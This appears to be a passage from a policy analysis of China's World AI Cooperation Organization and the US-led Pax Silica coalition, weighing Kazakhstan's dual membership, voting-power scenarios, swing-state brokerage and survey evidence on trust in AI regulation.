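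Two of the predictions that Guey and colleagues made before the signing look right so far. They expected few WAICO members to also belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Brazil and Serbia belong to both, and one or two of the African and Asian founders may too, but 38 states chosen at random would include about six GPAI members. They also expected no test of political values, and a group that includes both Iran and Brazil is very unlikely to have applied one. Vietnam was admitted despite its territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. An application from one of the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan would be stronger evidence of how open the group is, but none of the signatories named here recognises Taiwan.

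### What is known about the agreement

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives the fullest official description of WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI so that it develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

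Two other accounts describe what the organisation would do. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute expects common ways to classify the risks of large models, joint responses to deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks, and a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would probably matter most to the members, but only the institute mentions it, in an essay that argues for the Chinese approach.

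None of these accounts explains how members will vote, what organs the organisation will have, who will pay for it, how states can join later or leave, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. Those rules will determine how much influence a member has. Until they are known, the charter can't support the claim that WAICO gives poor countries a real say or that it is a front for Beijing.

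China was the first to ratify the treaty, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Chinese-language report of 9 November (曹 and 孙, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the organisation as something China was still setting up. At that point the other 37 founders had signed the treaty but were not yet fully bound by it. Such a state generally must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it has few other obligations under it.

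Kazakhstan's two memberships consisted, at least until November, of a non-binding declaration and an unratified treaty. This is convenient for a hedging state. If American pressure became too strong, Kazakhstan could delay ratification for years without formally withdrawing from anything.

### China's case for openness

WAICO offers membership to the many states that had no part in writing the best-known AI texts, whether or not they are democracies, allies or chipmakers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking about AI governance in general, but his presence at the signing gave the new body some of the UN's legitimacy.

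China's second argument concerns sovereignty. The government wrote in a position paper of 23 July that countries have the right "to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology, and it took the paper to a UN meeting on digital security in New York. Stanciuc traces the idea to China's 2023 AI initiative, which asked states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. A few weeks before the paper appeared, the US government had cut off all foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, including those in allied countries. Governments that had watched this happen could see the point of China's argument without trusting China.

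Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The institute that China Policy cites contrasts this with the conditions attached to American technology. This is the most dependable part of the Chinese offer, since anyone who has downloaded a model can use it without relying on promises.

The offer has limits. Sovereignty in this sense belongs to governments, and it protects their freedom to use AI for censorship or surveillance as much as their freedom to choose a supplier. China's mineral licences have also hurt countries that were not party to its dispute with Washington. And Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some leading Chinese models, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026). If it does, the models a developing country can download will gradually fall behind the ones Chinese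 companies use at home.

### An open door and a single host

The United States can offer admission to Pax Silica in return for a trade deal, as it perhaps did with India. China has promised WAICO membership to every country, so it cannot bargain with admission in the same way. Its influence over WAICO must come from other sources, most obviously drafting its text, hosting its staff and paying its bills.

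The eight states that signed at the end of July, two weeks after the first 29, accepted a finished agreement. They had no more say over its wording than Laos had over the G7's code for AI developers.

Money could matter more in the long run. WAICO's voting rule is not known, but if its 38 members decided by simple majority which computing centres to build, and China alone paid for them, a project would need 20 votes, including China's. By the Shapley value, China would then have half the power, because if members joined in random order, it would complete the winning group from any of the last 19 of the 38 places.

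| Invented rule | China's share | Each ordinary member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 38, money from a shared budget | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Majority of 38, China the only donor | 50% | 1.4% |
| Majority of 76, China the only donor | 50% | 0.7% |
| Majority of 38, either China or a second donor can pay | 13.5% | 2.0% |

When members share the budget, each new member slightly dilutes China's vote. When China is the only donor, doubling the membership leaves its share of the vote unchanged and halves every other member's. A host that funds the organisation therefore loses almost nothing by admitting new members, and it gains legitimacy and a larger market for its technology.

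The last row suggests that the other members should want a second donor, perhaps a Gulf investment fund. A second donor would cut China's share of the power by almost three quarters, to 13.5%, without any change in the voting rules. The new donor would also have 13.5%, and the ordinary members' combined share would rise from half to nearly three quarters.

Hosting the headquarters may give China less control than critics expect. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. But the UN did not depend on its host for nearly all its technology. Such a move would be much harder for an organisation whose host also supplied the money, the computers and the models.

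China's sovereignty paper offers a way to check whether WAICO changes rules elsewhere, which is a separate question from who holds power inside it. If wording on digital sovereignty starts to appear in UN texts because WAICO's members proposed it together, the organisation will have given them influence they lacked individually. The influence will be China's if the other members only vote for wording that China proposes.

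### Kazakhstan signs twice

Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Declaration has no clause about other memberships, and China accepted Kazakhstan as a founder of WAICO even though Kazakhstan had just joined the American group.

Both hosts made a point of welcoming Kazakhstan. Washington celebrated it as its first Central Asian partner. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary published in October by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in Shanghai President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of Guterres and two prime ministers. He argued in the speech that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. The seating and speaking order are a sign of Kazakhstan's standing, but no text or licence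 is known to have changed because of them.

Kazakhstan depends on the United States and China for different things. Both its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and it could not start the first until it received an American licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by Meta. In June the government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The site is planned to have 100,000 graphics processors and $10 billion of investment, with 186 megawatts of capacity opening in 2027. RUSI describes the Chinese contribution as parts of several layers of the AI stack, which are harder to add up than the American contribution.

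Hedging strengthens a state's bargaining position only where one side can replace what the other provides. Suppose Kazakhstan values American chips at 10 and the best Chinese substitute at 3. Washington can attach conditions that reduce the value of its chips to Kazakhstan by almost 7 before a threat to switch becomes believable. Better Chinese chips would lower that limit, but being a founding member of WAICO does not change it.

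Kazakhstan is in a stronger position as a seller. It has large reserves of critical minerals, which the United States wants because China dominates the existing supply. China could also buy them, so the United States has to compete. Kazakhstan's leverage comes from its reserves and the number of buyers, and it had this leverage before it joined either group.

### A letter that may never have gone out

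On 14 August, Martina reported on an internal State Department draft of a letter to the 35 signatories of June's AI Opportunity Statement. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It said a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

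The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. The department refused to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is still unclear whether any government received the letter. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, a Russian-language article, noted reports that Kazakhstan was under pressure to decide, but that pressure could have come by means other than the letter.

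Sending the letter would have changed the terms of Pax Silica after governments had accepted them. It would also have applied them to those of the 35 states that had signed only the statement, not the Declaration. And it would have reversed Jacob Helberg's rejection of a "purity test" for dealings with China.

The threat was also weaker than it sounded. If excluded, Kazakhstan would lose a share in joint investments and perhaps its planned mineral zone, but not the chips it needs most, because the Commerce Department decides on those. The United States would lose a mineral supplier it had just recruited. Exclusion would therefore hurt the side imposing it, as a refusal to sell chips does and the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club do not. Washington could make the penalty far more serious by also refusing chip licences, but the two departments would have to act together.

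Kazakhstan was still in both groups on 22 October, and RUSI found that it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. On 2 October the state telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, had signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company and a third partner to build a data centre. The dispute had apparently not deterred American investors.

The other governments' behaviour is harder to interpret. None of the other 24 Pax Silica signatories joined WAICO, but most of them had no reason to want to. At least eight of the nine states that joined WAICO after the first signing did so before Reuters published its story. The number of founding members did not rise between August and November, which could be because the leak frightened some governments off, but could equally be because the interested states had already signed. A leaked draft might also deter an undecided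 government as effectively as a letter that was actually sent, with less diplomatic damage.

The analyst Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), called Pax Silica good and overdue but questioned tying it to a choice between the two powers. Many governments already fear depending too much on the United States, and Bremmer doubted that they would want to rely on Trump's policies when those "might not have staying power". Exclusivity would require these governments to give up their alternative to the United States when they have reason to think they might need it.

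If the letter went out, or if its contents become policy, Kazakhstan will have influenced the rules of Pax Silica more than most members have, by making them stricter for everyone.

### Do swing states gain by standing in between?

Some scholars think states like Kazakhstan can do more than collect benefits from both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) develops the idea of "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical ability and political freedom to mediate between the United States and China.

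The argument begins with the fact that AI developers cannot fully explain how their models reach their outputs, and that companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep the details secret. Regulators therefore check procedures rather than the models themselves, through certificates, audits and compulsory disclosure. This gives authority to whoever runs the checks. Washington and Beijing cannot reliably verify each other's models or promises, so a third state with trusted institutions and ties to both could certify systems, or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. In return, it would get a say in those rules.

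Tran finds three versions of this. South Korea delays and hedges, and it got temporary permission to keep sending American tools to Korean chip factories in China. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects, and companies have used its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template. India changes the terms of the debate. For example, it used the 2023 G20 summit to shift attention from precaution towards development.

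South Korea's leverage came from American dependence on its memory chips, and it would have had that leverage even if it had never mediated between anyone. India's record is better evidence that a state can gain influence as a broker. Its 2026 summit produced the first declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed, although the declaration committed them to very little.

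Tran chose three swing states that fit the idea, South Korea, Singapore and India, and did not compare them with similar states that took sides. The paper also does not offer a full causal theory. All three states have since signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration, which places them in the American inner circle, and none of them is in WAICO. This fits the idea poorly, though they may still mediate informally.

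Kazakhstan has clearly hedged by getting something from each side, but a broker has to change what the two sides accept from each other. There is no sign that Kazakhstan has carried a proposal between Shanghai and Washington in either direction, and it lacks the kind of trusted testing institutions on which Tran's argument depends.

**Indonesia** is also a founder of WAICO, and its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed for it. It has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration but may get a place in the American scheme for faster cargo checks. Since November, many buyers in Indonesia have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips. The same requirement applies in Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, so the rule is not obviously a response to Indonesia's position between the blocs, though that position did not protect Indonesia from it.

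The Gulf states have gained the most, largely by giving up their position between the United States and China. The Emirati company G42 worked closely with Chinese suppliers until late 2023, when it began replacing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the large permits for Nvidia chips came later. G42's Chinese ties had given it something to trade, so hedging was most valuable when it ended, and a state can make that trade only once. A headline on the page of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) attributes a further easing of American chip controls for the Emirates to their support in the conflict with Iran, which is also a reward for alignment.

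Emirati officials still describe their aim as independence. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Omran Sharaf calls it "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also argues that the United States needs other countries to use its technology if it wants to keep its global position. This is a sound bargaining argument for a rich customer because such a customer could buy elsewhere, even if it does not intend to.

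**Brazil** probably comes closest to what Tran describes, although it isn't one of the paper's cases. It has accepted the OECD's AI principles, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, is a founder of WAICO, and chaired the BRICS group in 2025 when it issued its statement on AI governance. Brazil can therefore take part in drafting on both sides. Its best opportunity to shape a text came from the rotating BRICS chair, a year before WAICO existed. Like Indonesia, it is now on the American list of countries whose buyers need a chip licence, so its memberships have not brought easier access to hardware.

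Across these cases, states improved their terms of access when they had something the other side wanted, such as memory chips, minerals, money or ties to China that they could offer to cut. They gained influence over texts mostly by chairing or hosting meetings. Belonging to rival coalitions at the same time has not yet visibly produced either result, but this is to be expected because there is only one example and it is less than half a year old.

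### What surveys add

Part of this can be checked with surveys, because a broker needs other people's trust and a coalition leader benefits from it. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share across countries who did was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

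Trust does not seem to be the main source of influence. The EU is much more trusted than the United States, but it had very little frontier AI of its own, joined the American partnership a year later and conceded a good deal to American negotiators over the Council of Europe's convention. Public trust may help the EU's rules spread, but it has not given the EU control over anyone's access to models.

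China's low figure should be interpreted cautiously. Pew's sample leaned towards richer countries and American allies, and did not include Kazakhstan or any Gulf state. It included Indonesia and Brazil, but not most of the other known founders of WAICO. Pew also did the fieldwork before the American cut-off of June 2026, which may have lowered trust in the United States.

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys around 2,000 people in Southeast Asia each year who work in research, business, government, the media and civil society. It asks whether ASEAN should align with China or the United States if forced to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, but in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States. Respondents volunteer and are not randomly sampled, so this three-point swing could come from a slightly different mix of people.

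Differences between countries are much larger. The answers from early 2024 predate both coalitions, so membership cannot have affected them.

| Country | Would choose, 2024 | Group its government joined in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | United States, 83% | Pax Silica |
| Vietnam | United States, 79% | WAICO |
| Singapore | United States, 62% | Pax Silica |
| Brunei | China, 70% | WAICO |
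| Laos | China, 71% | WAICO |
| Indonesia | China, 73% | WAICO |

In five of the six countries, the government joined the group led by the power its elites already preferred. This looks like the selection that Davis and Pratt found in economic organisations, and it makes it harder to conclude that either coalition changed any country's alignment. The exception is Vietnam, where respondents strongly preferred the United States but the government joined the Chinese organisation, perhaps because WAICO required so little that joining did not feel like choosing a side. ISEAS asks which power respondents would prefer "if ASEAN were forced" to choose, but these governments don't face a forced choice unless Washington enforces something like the August letter.
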